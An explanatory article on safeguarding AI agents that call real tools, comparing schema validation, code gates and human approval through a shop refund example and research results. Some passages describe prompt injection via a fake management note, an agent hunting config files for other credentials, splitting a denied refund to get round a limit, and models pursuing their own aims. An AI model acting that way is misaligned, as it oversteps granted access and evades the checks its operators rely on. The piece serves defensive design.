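# Human approval, hard code gates and strict schema validation for AI agents that act on real systems

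## What are the three safeguards, and where does each one act?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop. Companies now connect agents to tools that issue refunds, change databases and send messages, so an agent's mistake can, for example, pay out the wrong sum. Companies can place three safeguards between an agent's request and its effect. Strict schema validation rejects requests that have the wrong form. A hard code gate is ordinary program code outside the model that allows or refuses a request by fixed rules. Human approval pauses the agent until a person allows or denies the request.

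The three safeguards use different information, so they stop different errors. An online shop's customer-service agent with a tool for refunding orders shows how.

### What a tool call is

A language model produces text and nothing else. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes the division of labour. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a schema: a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values of a call. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. The developer's program then runs the operation. The whole loop goes like this:

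1. The program sends the model the conversation so far and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with ordinary text or with one or more tool calls.
3. The program runs each call and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The program sends the longer conversation back, and the loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call or stops for some other reason, such as a length limit.

The shop's refund tool is a function, `issue_refund(order_id, amount_cents, currency, reason)`. A customer writes that the lamp she ordered arrived broken and that she wants her money back. The agent looks up the order, finds that the lamp cost $45, and writes this call:

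```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order_id": "A-20817",
    "amount_cents": 4500,
    "currency": "USD",
    "reason": "Lamp arrived broken"
  }
}
```

The call is still only text at this point, and the shop's program can discard it before any money moves. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, treats the model as an untrusted component. The model can reach the outside world only through the program that runs its calls, and AWS puts the controls there.

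*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes one workable order for the checks. The system rejects a malformed call with an error message. A policy then marks each well-formed call as "allow", "deny" or "prompt", and only calls marked "prompt" go to a person. The person never sees a denied call, so they can't approve it by mistake. They don't see allowed calls either, so whoever writes the policy also decides how much the approver has to read.

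### The schema check

The schema for `issue_refund` might require exactly four fields: the order number and the reason as text, the amount as a whole number, and the currency as one of three codes. A program can check the finished call against the schema and reject it if it doesn't match. Or the model's provider can use constrained decoding, which applies the schema while the model is writing by blocking every token (a word fragment) that would break it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* states that constrained decoding guarantees a valid tool name and arguments that match the schema. Without it, a model might write the text "2" where the program needs the number 2, or leave out a required field.

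Schema validation checks only the call itself against rules the developer wrote in advance, so the same call always gets the same result. If the amount must be a whole number of cents, the check rejects "45 dollars" because it is text. It accepts 450000, even though that would pay the customer $4,500 for a $45 lamp. A schema could set a fixed maximum, but the right maximum for this call is the price of the order, which is stored in the shop's database.

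When a validator rejects a finished call, the program typically returns the error to the model, which can then correct the call. Constrained decoding prevents the model from generating a malformed call, so there is none to reject.

### The gate

A gate can use facts that are not in the call, such as who is logged in, what the order cost, whether a refund has already gone out and what day it is. The shop's gate could stop the $4,500 refund by checking that the order belongs to the customer in this conversation and that total refunds on it do not exceed the price she paid.

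The AWS post adds two more rules, written in a policy language called Cedar. One permits refunds below $500, and the other forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order date. In Cedar, a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit" rule, and the system refuses whatever no rule permits. AWS stresses that identical requests always get the same decision, regardless of the order in which the program evaluates the rules. Requests are identical only if the facts match as well as the call, so the same refund call can pass on day 89 and fail on day 91.

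A gate's reliability depends partly on where its facts come from. In AWS's 90-day rule, the model supplies the order date as an argument of the call, so a wrong date can let an old order through even when the rule is correct. AWS draws this distinction in a different policy, on bulk discounts, where the customer's status comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model's call. The shop's `issue_refund` has no date field, and its gate uses the order number to look up the date in the order records. The model still chooses the order number, and the gate can only check whether a refund on that order is allowed.

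The shop's managers and developers set the rules here before any customer writes in, and the code applies them. When the gate denies a call, the program tells the agent, preferably with the reason. The agent can then explain the rule to the customer or pass the case to a colleague. It can also try something else, which is sometimes a problem. For example, an agent that is denied a $600 refund may try two refunds of $300.

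### The person

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes human approval as a pause in the agent's run. Before the tool executes, the program records an interruption and returns the pending call with a saved state of the run. Someone approves or rejects the call, and the run continues from the saved state. The program can store that state, so the decision may come hours later.

The developer determines what the person learns about the call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* lists the details that the software supplies, including the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the approval prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description of it. The user can answer yes, yes to this and similar commands in future, or no. Some prompts also let the user hand later approvals to a second model, which is the default mode for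 terminal sessions in recent versions.

A human approver may catch a mistake that the other two safeguards miss, because a person may know what the customer wanted. Suppose the customer has another recent order, A-20790, for a $60 kettle that arrived intact, and the agent tries to refund the kettle by mistake. The call passes the schema check, and it passes the gate because the order is hers, it is recent, and the amount matches the price. A support worker who has read her message knows she complained about a lamp and can refuse the refund. A supervisor who sees only the tool's name and four arguments has the order number and the words "Lamp arrived broken", but nothing to show that the order was for a kettle.

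The same call can also get different answers. Two supervisors can disagree about a refund, and one supervisor can decide differently on Monday morning than on Friday evening.

When a person refuses a call in Claude Code and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the denial and the agent continues working. A refusal without a comment normally ends the agent's turn. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the call if a review times out. The same default suits refunds, because it delays the customer's refund, whereas the opposite default would approve the refund without a supervisor's decision.

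### Instructions and enforced rules

The shop could also write "Never refund more than $500" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. That takes one line and no programming, but the model may ignore it, whereas the three safeguards are rules that a program enforces outside the model. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the program allows. Jin and colleagues likewise do not assume that natural-language instructions are a reliable security boundary.

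Part of the reason is that models make mistakes. The deeper reason, which Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, is that the operator's instructions, the customer's message and any document the agent opens typically reach the model as one sequence of tokens, all processed in the same way. The markers that label the operator's part are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that training alone can never guarantee that a model will not treat data as a command. They compare the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that by sending commands and data through separate channels, rather than by trying to build a database that recognises suspicious text.

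Bhattarai and Vu's claim is about guarantees. They accept that training can make attacks succeed less often, and they do not say that attackers will compromise every agent. They propose that the model suggest an action, a fixed program decide whether to allow it, and a trusted component execute it. The guarantee holds only if the program is correct and every call passes through it. AWS states the second condition explicitly for its own product, which evaluates the calls that pass through its gateway, outside the agent's code.

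Human approval is also partly enforced. The program will not run the tool until a person answers, whatever the model writes, but the person's answer is not fixed in advance. Bhattarai and Vu concede that no kind of enforcement settles whether a permitted action is a good one. For example, a $45 refund for a broken lamp satisfies every rule above even if the lamp never broke.

### Where harmful calls come from

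Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The list comes from programming work but also applies to refunds.

The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent in Anthropic's records hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A refund agent might read a complaint about one broken lamp and also refund the three intact lamps in the order as a gesture of goodwill.

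An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. Anthropic's example is an agent that assumes a shared resource is a test copy. The refund agent could assume the live payment system is the test version and issue a trial refund that pays out real money.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a customer could paste a fake note from the shop's management into the complaint form, stating that all of this customer's past orders qualify for a full refund.

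The last case is a model that pursues its own aims. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time, though it evaluates every model it releases for this behavior.

Anthropic notes that the remedy is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. A gate can block a request for $4,500 without determining why the agent made it. But the cause affects how likely the gate is to catch the call. An honest mistake can produce any value, and some mistakes happen to break a rule, while an attacker who has learned that the limit is $500 will ask for $499 and pass the gate.

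### Misses, false blocks and reversible actions

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful call through (a miss, or false negative) or by stopping a legitimate one (a false block, or false positive). AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small false block. It requires refunds to be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is wrongly refused.

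The miss rate is the share of harmful calls that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate calls that the safeguard stops. If an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful, a gate with a false-block rate of 1% stops about 100 legitimate calls and at most 10 harmful ones. Even if it catches every harmful call, about 90% of the calls it stops are legitimate. Tightening a rule usually reduces misses but increases false blocks. For example, if the shop lowers its refund limit from $500 to $50, the gate stops both wrong and correct refunds between those amounts.

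How much harm a miss does depends on whether the action is reversible, meaning that the operator can undo it completely. A change to a file is reversible if the operator has kept the earlier version. Jin and colleagues count commands that delete, overwrite, send or publish among those with irreversible side effects. A refund can't be reliably reversed, because the shop can ask the customer to return the money but can't count on getting it back.

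For the refund call, the three safeguards compare as follows.

| Safeguard | Information it works from | Who decides | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict schema validation | The call alone | The developer, in advance, by writing the schema | The order's price, owner and history; what the customer asked for |
| Hard code gate | The call and the current records | The shop, in advance, by setting the rules | What the customer asked for; whether the lamp really broke |
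| Human approval | The approval prompt, and whatever else the person has read or looks up | The person, case by case | Whatever the prompt omits and the person does not look up; often, whether the lamp really broke |

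## Which errors does strict schema validation catch?

Strict schema validation catches errors of form, such as a missing field, text where the program needs a number, or an amount above a fixed limit. It can't catch a well-formed call that refunds the wrong order. Its value depends on how many of an agent's mistakes are errors of form, and in the available tests most are not. Forcing a small model to write valid calls can also make it write more wrong ones.

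### A schema for the refund call

Developers usually write these schemas in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing what a piece of JSON may contain. A schema for the shop's `issue_refund` tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "currency", "reason"],
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{5}$"},
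    "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000},
    "currency": {"enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP"]},
    "reason": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

The `required` line makes all four fields compulsory, and `additionalProperties: false` bans any others. An order number must be the letter A, a hyphen and five digits. The amount must be a whole number of cents, no more than 50,000 ($500), and `enum` lists the permitted currencies.

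The customer wants $45 back for the broken lamp on order A-20817. The five versions of the call below are all faulty, and each has the reason "Lamp arrived broken".

| `order_id` | `amount_cents` | `currency` | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-20817 | "4500" | USD | The amount is text | Rejected |
| A-20817 | 4500 | US$ | The currency is not on the list | Rejected |
| A-20817 | 450000 | USD | $4,500 is above the maximum | Rejected |
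| A-20790 | 6000 | USD | The order is for the kettle, which arrived intact | Accepted |
| A-20817 | 45000 | USD | $450 is ten times the price of the lamp | Accepted |

Only one of the three rejected calls, the $4,500 refund, would have cost the shop money. The other two contain the right refund in an invalid format. Both accepted calls pay out money the shop doesn't owe for the lamp.

No fixed maximum fits every order, and looking up the price is the gate's job.

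### Checking a finished call

The simpler way to apply a schema is to check the finished call. The program parses the text as JSON and compares each field with the schema. If something doesn't fit, the program returns an error message that identifies the field and the fault, and the model can retry a fixed number of times.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator where an agent can try out its tool calls before using the real tools. The rule-based part of its checker confirms that the tool exists, that every required argument is present and that no unknown arguments are included. It then checks types, numeric ranges, permitted values and text patterns. On a set of single-call tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92.25% without retries to 96.50% with up to three, and most of the gain came from the first retry. The agent also received simulated results and a second model's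 judgment of whether it had finished the task, so schema errors explain only part of that gain. On longer tasks, removing argument checking from the full system lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.5%, while removing the judgment of task completion lowered it to 61.5%.

A retry works well when the model had the right value but wrote it in the wrong format, as with the text "4500". It is less clearly useful when the value itself is wrong. An agent that reads "the maximum is 50000" may simply send 50000. In Gecko, a helper model separately checks the meaning of arguments and is instructed to name the faulty argument and the reason without suggesting a correct value. The same approach seems sensible for a refund limit.

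### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding changes how the software picks:

1. Before the model starts writing, the software compiles the schema into a grammar or a state machine, which records what may legally come next at every point in the call.
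2. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every illegal token to zero.
4. It picks from the tokens that remain, updates its position in the grammar and returns to step 2.

If *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, and *L* is the set of legal tokens, the new probability of a legal token *t* is *p(t)* divided by the sum of *p* over *L*. This redistributes the illegal tokens' probability among the legal ones without changing the legal tokens' relative odds.

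Suppose the lamp had cost $45.50, and the model has so far written `"amount_cents": 45`. The model is likely to write the price in dollars, so it gives 70% probability to a full stop, 20% to the digit 5 and 10% to a comma that ends the number. The schema requires a whole number, so the software blocks the full stop. The digit 5 now has a probability of two thirds and leads towards the correct value, 4550. The comma has the remaining third and would produce a refund of 45 cents, which is wrong but fits the schema. A program that checked the finished call instead would have rejected 45.50 and asked the model to try again.

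The large providers sell this as a feature. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* distinguishes it from the company's older JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but not a match with the schema. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's launch announcement from August 2024, reports that a newer model with the feature scored 100% on the company's own tests of complex schemas, against less than 40% for an older model without it. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand schemas better, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

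However, a provider may not enforce the whole schema. AWS's constrained decoding does not support numeric minimums and maximums or limits on text length, so it would allow the $4,500 refund in the table, and the shop would also have to check the finished call.

Even where a decoder can enforce a maximum, checking the value afterwards may be better. If the limit is 50,000 cents and a model is about to write 450000, the decoder blocks the final zero and the number ends at 45000. The $4,500 refund becomes a $450 refund, which is still wrong, and nobody receives an error message.

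### How many mistakes are mistakes of form?

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with the expected function and arguments. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) used it to test three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with and without a schema enforced during decoding. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time even without the schema, and enforcing it left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks this gain probably came from calls with the right content in the wrong form, but the published figures don't track individual calls, so they can't confirm it.

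Even though their calls were all perfectly formed, each of these models got more than 40% of them wrong. The models are small by current standards, and the samples were also small, with 40 items per category for each of five random seeds.

The same tests included requests that none of the available tools could handle, where the right response was to call no tool. Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 79.0% and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. A schema for `issue_refund` doesn't catch this kind of mistake, because the agent can issue a well-formed refund when a customer has only asked when the shop opens.

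Zhang and colleagues tested Gecko's argument checker on tasks from an earlier version of the Berkeley benchmark. The checker detected 100% of syntactic errors, such as wrong types, and between 63% and 71% of semantic errors, depending on which helper model it used. It also accepted every correct argument.

The helper model, not the schema, detects semantic errors. It reads the tool's description and the user's request and judges whether each value makes sense. In one example, a tool for looking up share prices expects a stock ticker, AAPL, but the agent supplies "Apple Inc." Both are text, so the type check passes. The helper is told to accept an argument whenever it is unsure, which probably explains some of the errors it misses.

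A developer could turn that mistake into an error of form by adding a pattern that permits only one to five capital letters. The schema would then reject "Apple Inc.", but would still accept MSFT, Microsoft's ticker, in a request about Apple. Such a pattern is worth adding wherever a field has a recognisable format. The pattern for order numbers in the refund schema likewise rejects "the lamp order" but accepts the kettle's number.

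Zhang and colleagues also classified the errors in 47 Berkeley tasks that an agent failed alone and solved after rehearsing in Gecko. Of the 19 single-turn cases, 10 involved missing or extra calls and 7 involved wrong content in an argument. Only 2 involved a missing parameter, the only category that a list of required fields reliably catches. In the 28 longer tasks, the most common error was an incomplete plan, followed by wrong arguments and wrong choices of tool. The sample leaves out failures that Gecko could not repair, so it only roughly indicates how often each error occurs.

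Larger models make fewer mistakes but still make some. In τ²-bench, which Zhang and colleagues also used, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and must follow rules on matters such as refunds. A run succeeds only if the agent gives the customer all the required information and leaves the database in the correct final state. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 85.1% of the shop runs. Some of the failures may be harmless omissions, but checking the final state of the database comes closer to measuring what matters to a shop than checking the form of the calls.

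The smallest models make many structural errors, and constrained decoding helps them considerably. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fit the schema, and with constraints all of them did. These percentages are less precise than they look, since 78.6% is 11 tasks out of 14.

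Constrained decoding fixed values of the wrong type but not a missing call. Two models read a receipt correctly but wrote the prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks. The constraint forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were right. Another task required two calls, a web search followed by an email. The smallest model made only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted any output with at least one call. A schema that required two calls would have blocked this output, but it would also have blocked correct outputs for every request that needed just one.

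A third model made both calls under the constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because Chavan's scoring checked whether each required parameter was present.

### Can the constraint make answers worse?

Unlike in the earlier cases, the constraint did real damage in a test reported in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026). Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar tool calls under each of two conditions. In one, a prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. In the other, a decoder enforced the schema for the same call. Ray counted a call as correct only if its date, start time, duration, attendee and topic all matched the request.

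Every output in both conditions fitted the schema, but 91.5% of the calls were correct with the prompt alone, compared with 48.0% with the enforced schema. The difference is 43.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 36 to 51).

Of the 104 wrong calls under the enforced schema, 102 had the wrong duration and no other error. For one request, a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the duration to 180 minutes. The schema accepted any whole number of at least 1, so a calendar would have booked three hours. A maximum of 120 would have caught this error, but it would also have rejected correct calls for three-hour meetings.

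Ray's general explanation is that a small model has little spare capacity, so satisfying a schema competes with solving the task. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the duration suffered and the date did not. The calendar test also used only one model, one schema and one decoding engine. Ray repeated some experiments on a second engine, but with short puzzles instead of the calendar.

The puzzles involved simple arithmetic, logic and keeping track of objects. In the main run, which used three small models, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% with the prompt alone to 100%. The share that was both valid and correct fell slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%, while the share that was valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. That rise is worrying for an agent with real tools, because a program can reject malformed calls but would let valid ones through even when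 they are wrong. Of the outputs that would have reached a tool, about one in five was correct with the prompt alone and about one in nine with the schema.

Whether larger models pay the same price is harder to settle. The table gives accuracy with and without an enforced schema.

| Model | Task | Without | With | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 mixed tasks | 77.1% | 98.6% | Chavan |
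| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Calendar calls | 91.5% | 48.0% | Ray |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Puzzles | 39.0% | 23.7% | Ray |
| Qwen3-8B | School mathematics | 95.1% | 93.9% | Verma |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 80.5% | 55.2% | Verma |
| gpt-oss-20b | School mathematics | 79.5% | 75.1% | Verma |
| Qwen3-8B | Berkeley tool calls | 52.0% | 57.5% | Verma |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Berkeley tool calls | 55.5% | 55.5% | Verma |

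In the mathematics rows, the model without an enforced schema was still prompted for JSON. Verma tested that request separately and found that it made little difference. It lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on one model and raised it on the other two, so the damage came from enforcement. The result for gpt-oss-20b is noisy, and Verma treats it as secondary.

Size alone doesn't predict the loss, since the two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 24 points on the same mathematics problems. The task matters at least as much. Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 percentage points when it had to put a mathematical answer straight into JSON, but lost nothing on tool calls. The constraint may hurt when the model needs to work something out and the schema leaves no room for intermediate steps. This explanation fits most of the table but not the calendar task, where the model only had to copy a duration from the request.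 That is another reason to treat the 43.5-point figure as a warning rather than a typical value.

If a model often writes malformed calls without the constraint, the constraint can also save enough correct answers to outweigh the harm it does. This seems to have happened in Chavan's tests. SmolLM2, one of the models in Ray's main run, also became more accurate under the schema.

The harm also does not seem to be inherent in constraints. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) presents a method for diffusion models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The method applies the constraint to the whole sequence, and it raised the accuracy of Dream-7B on Berkeley tasks from 63.9% to 71.5%. It does not carry over directly to most commercial agents, because their models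 write from left to right.

The largest model in any of these comparisons has 20 billion parameters. No comparison tests a frontier model with and without the constraint, so we don't know whether the constraint makes such models less accurate. A company can test its own agent fairly cheaply by running a few hundred typical requests with and without the constraint and comparing the values in the calls with the right answers.

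### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If the trouble is that the model has to solve the task and satisfy the schema at the same time, the obvious remedy is to separate the two. The model first works through the task in unconstrained text, then writes the call under the schema with that reasoning in its context.

Ray tried this on the puzzles with four small models. When the schema had room only for an answer, 26.8% of the outputs were correct. The figure was 36.5% when the schema also had a field for a short rationale, and 40.7% when the models reasoned in full before any formatting. Each model was tested on only 20 examples of each type of task, and Ray presents the experiment as guidance for design rather than proof. The paper also reports 91.5% for delayed formatting on the calendar task, but that isn't evidence for the remedy, because a program simply rewrote the prompt-only answers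 in the required format and the figure could hardly have been different.

An agent that calls tools may already work roughly this way. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, relays an explanation from the 2024 launch that OpenAI's function calling could return ordinary text along with a call, whereas its structured responses contained only JSON. The model can use text before the call to work things out. For the refund tool, the agent could state which item arrived broken, which order it belongs to and what it cost before filling in any field. A developer who wants the working inside the call can put `reason` before `amount_cents`, since a model that writes from left to right can only use what it has already written.

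The remedy recovers accuracy lost to the constraint, but it doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood the request. Such an agent will still wrongly choose the kettle when it reasons, then format the kettle's order number correctly.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away about 52.4 million crypto tokens when it meant to make a small gift. Its maker, Nik Pash, describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a Twitter account, a wallet containing $50,000 and permission to trade. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

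One day the agent stopped responding because it had produced a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected the request. The faulty call stayed in the saved conversation, so every later request included it and failed too. Pash had to start a new session. The agent caught up by reading its old transcripts and relearned the habit of giving tokens away, but not that it already owned millions of them.

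A stranger then asked for 4 SOL (a cryptocurrency), worth about $320, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. According to Pash, the agent bought about $300 worth of its token and only afterwards checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent everything.

Other reports give other causes. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog (2026) reports an X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a raw number from the software and sent 52.439 million. This is at least possible, because 52,439 tokens were worth roughly $250 at the time. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the transfer to a misreading of the stranger's request. Pash had access to the agent and its transcripts, so his version deserves the most weight,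 though nobody appears to have confirmed it independently.

The value of the loss is just as uncertain. The agent posted that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars, and ForkLog also values the tokens at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 somewhat later. Pash puts their value at roughly $450,000. The recipient sold them for about $40,000 because such a large sale pushed the price down.

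Whichever of these accounts is correct, the transfer could have been a well-formed call. Required fields, correct types, a ban on extra fields and a minimum value would not have stopped it. A check that the wallet held enough tokens would also have passed, because the wallet did hold enough.

A fixed maximum on the number of tokens per transfer would have blocked the mistaken transfer. At the prices in these reports, a $300 gift was between 35,000 and 63,000 tokens. A maximum of 100,000 would have allowed the gift and rejected 52.4 million, whichever explanation of the mistake is right. If the agent had then retried with 100,000, the gift would have cost less than $1,000.

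But a limit set in tokens goes out of date as the price changes. If the price had halved, a $300 gift could have needed more than 100,000 tokens, and the schema would have blocked it. Pash could instead have built a tool that took the gift in dollars, with a maximum of $500, and had ordinary code convert it to tokens at the current price. The agent would then have written 300, and its confusion about the balance would not have affected the transfer.

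## What can a hard code gate prevent, and when does it fail?

A hard code gate can stop any call that breaks a rule, if a program can check the rule against the call and the current records. In a benchmark test, four small gates raised an airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. But a gate with a faulty rule stops the wrong calls, and even a correct gate can't stop an agent that reaches the same system by another route. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted a company's live database this way.

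### A gate for refunds

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of three inputs:

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The function reads records but never changes them, and it doesn't consult a language model.

A gate for the shop's `issue_refund` tool could look like this. The model writes `call`, and the shop's program supplies `session`, which holds the logged-in customer's identity and complaint number.

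```text
function refund_gate(call, session, db):
    order = db.find_order(call.order_id)
    if order is missing or order.customer != session.customer:
        return reject("No such order for this customer")
    if call.currency != order.currency:
        return reject("Wrong currency")
    if db.has_refund(order, session.complaint):
        return reject("This complaint already has a refund")
    if db.refunded_so_far(order) + call.amount_cents > order.paid_cents:
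        return reject("Refund exceeds what the customer paid")
    if db.refunded_today(call.currency) + call.amount_cents > DAILY_CAP:
        return reject("Daily refund limit reached")
    return allow
```

The $450 refund that passed the schema fails here, because the customer paid only $45. The mistaken refund for the kettle still passes.

The daily cap limits the damage when a call satisfies every other rule. Suppose the cap is $2,000 and an attacker has several genuine orders of $499 each. The gate allows four refunds, totaling $1,996, and rejects the fifth. It then rejects almost all other customers' refunds until midnight, so the shop should have the program alert someone well before the total reaches the cap.

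The rule against duplicates is needed because the price rule limits only the total, so it can allow the same partial refund twice. Suppose the shop agrees to refund $10 for a scratch on the lamp, the connection fails before the agent gets an answer, and the agent tries again. The two refunds add up to $20, which is below the $45 limit, so only the duplicate rule stops the second one.

The shop has to decide what counts as a duplicate. If the gate allowed only one refund per order, it would refuse a customer whose second item breaks a week later. If it checked only for a repeated tool-call ID, it would miss the agent's second attempt, because a new call gets a new ID. Checking the complaint number avoids both problems, as long as the agent can't open new complaints itself. It also stops the agent from splitting one large refund into two smaller ones.

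### Two refunds at the same moment

This gate has a flaw that testing one call at a time won't reveal. Suppose the customer complains about the broken lamp by chat and again by email, and two copies of the agent handle the complaints at the same time. Each requests a $45 refund. The complaints have different numbers, so only the price rule can stop the second refund.

| Step | Chat agent's call | Email agent's call | Refunds on record |
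|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads $0 refunded so far | | $0 |
| 2 | | Gate reads $0 refunded so far | $0 |
| 3 | Gate allows $45 | Gate allows $45 | $0 |
| 4 | Program records the refund | | $45 |
| 5 | | Program records the refund | $90 |

Both gates applied the rule correctly to the data they read, but the shop still refunded $90 for a $45 lamp. The email agent's gate checked a total that was out of date by the time the program recorded its refund.

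To prevent this, the program has to put the check and the write into one transaction, a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. A transaction alone may not be enough, because many databases by default let two transactions read the same record at once. The program therefore locks the record before the gate reads it:

```text
begin transaction
    lock the order's record and the record of today's total
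    decision = refund_gate(call, session, db)
    if decision is allow:
        record the refund as "pending" and add it to today's total
commit
if decision is allow:
    send the refund to the payment company, with the refund's ID
```

The email agent's transaction now waits until the chat agent's has finished. It then reads that the shop has already refunded $45, so the gate rejects the call. The lock on the day's total protects the cap in the same way. Without it, two refunds on different orders could each fit under the cap but together exceed it.

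The money moves outside the transaction, because the payment company's system isn't part of the shop's database. The program therefore records the refund as pending before it pays. A pending refund counts towards both totals, so a second call can't refund the same money. If the program crashes before it sends the payment, it finds the pending record when it restarts and sends the payment. If the shop paid first and recorded the refund afterwards, a crash in between would leave no record of the payment in the shop's database, and the gate would allow the same refund again.

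The program may also send the payment and never receive an answer. If the payment company recognises repeated IDs and pays only once, as many do, the program can repeat the request with the same ID. Otherwise, someone at the shop has to find out whether the money went out before the program tries again.

### When no rule applies, or the gate crashes

Suppose the shop adds a tool that issues store credit, and nobody writes a rule for it. If the program runs every call that no gate rejects, the agent can give away unlimited credit, and the shop may not notice for months. If the program refuses every call that no rule allows, the tool doesn't work, and the developer finds out in the first test. Under default refusal, a forgotten rule causes a false block, which people complain about, rather than a miss.

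Reddy and colleagues let every call run unless one of their gates rejects it. This default makes sense in an experiment on four particular rules, but would be a poor choice for a shop that keeps adding tools.

The order of the rules matters too. Jin and colleagues run fixed safety checks before the ordinary rules and keep task-specific restrictions separate, so that a broad "allow" rule can't override either.

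A gate is a program, and it can crash. For example, if an old order has no price on record, comparing the refund with the price could cause an error. When a gate crashes in Reddy and colleagues' system, the program logs the error and runs the call anyway, which engineers call failing open. Reddy and colleagues did this so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate calls. In a benchmark, this can at worst produce a wrong score, but in the shop it would remove the refund limit from every order without a price. An attacker who discovered this could look for such orders.

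The shop should therefore fail closed, which means refusing the refund when the gate crashes. A database fault would then stop all refunds until someone repairs it. A shop that can't accept this could send the affected calls to a person instead. Failing open, which means letting the call through, is reasonable where blocking does more harm than a wrong call. An example is a tool that freezes stolen gift cards, since the shop can easily unfreeze a card it froze by mistake.

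### Four gates for an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the benchmark with simulated customers. The airline's tools are permissive, meaning they run any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. For example, the cancellation tool may check only that the booking exists. The conditions for cancelling are in a policy document that the model is supposed to follow. If the model overlooks a condition, the tool cancels the booking without returning an error.

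The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, and a second model played the customer. The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. Without gates, it succeeded in 74 of the 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the database ended in the wrong state although no tool had reported an error. Gates could not have prevented all of these failures, because an agent that skips a required step also leaves the database in the wrong state.

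With the four gates, the agent succeeded in 105 runs. The gain of 12.4 percentage points has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 4.0 to 21.2. However, Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds per task and got almost the same gain, with the success rate rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks in all five attempts, up from 8% without the gates.

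Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call. The success rate on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

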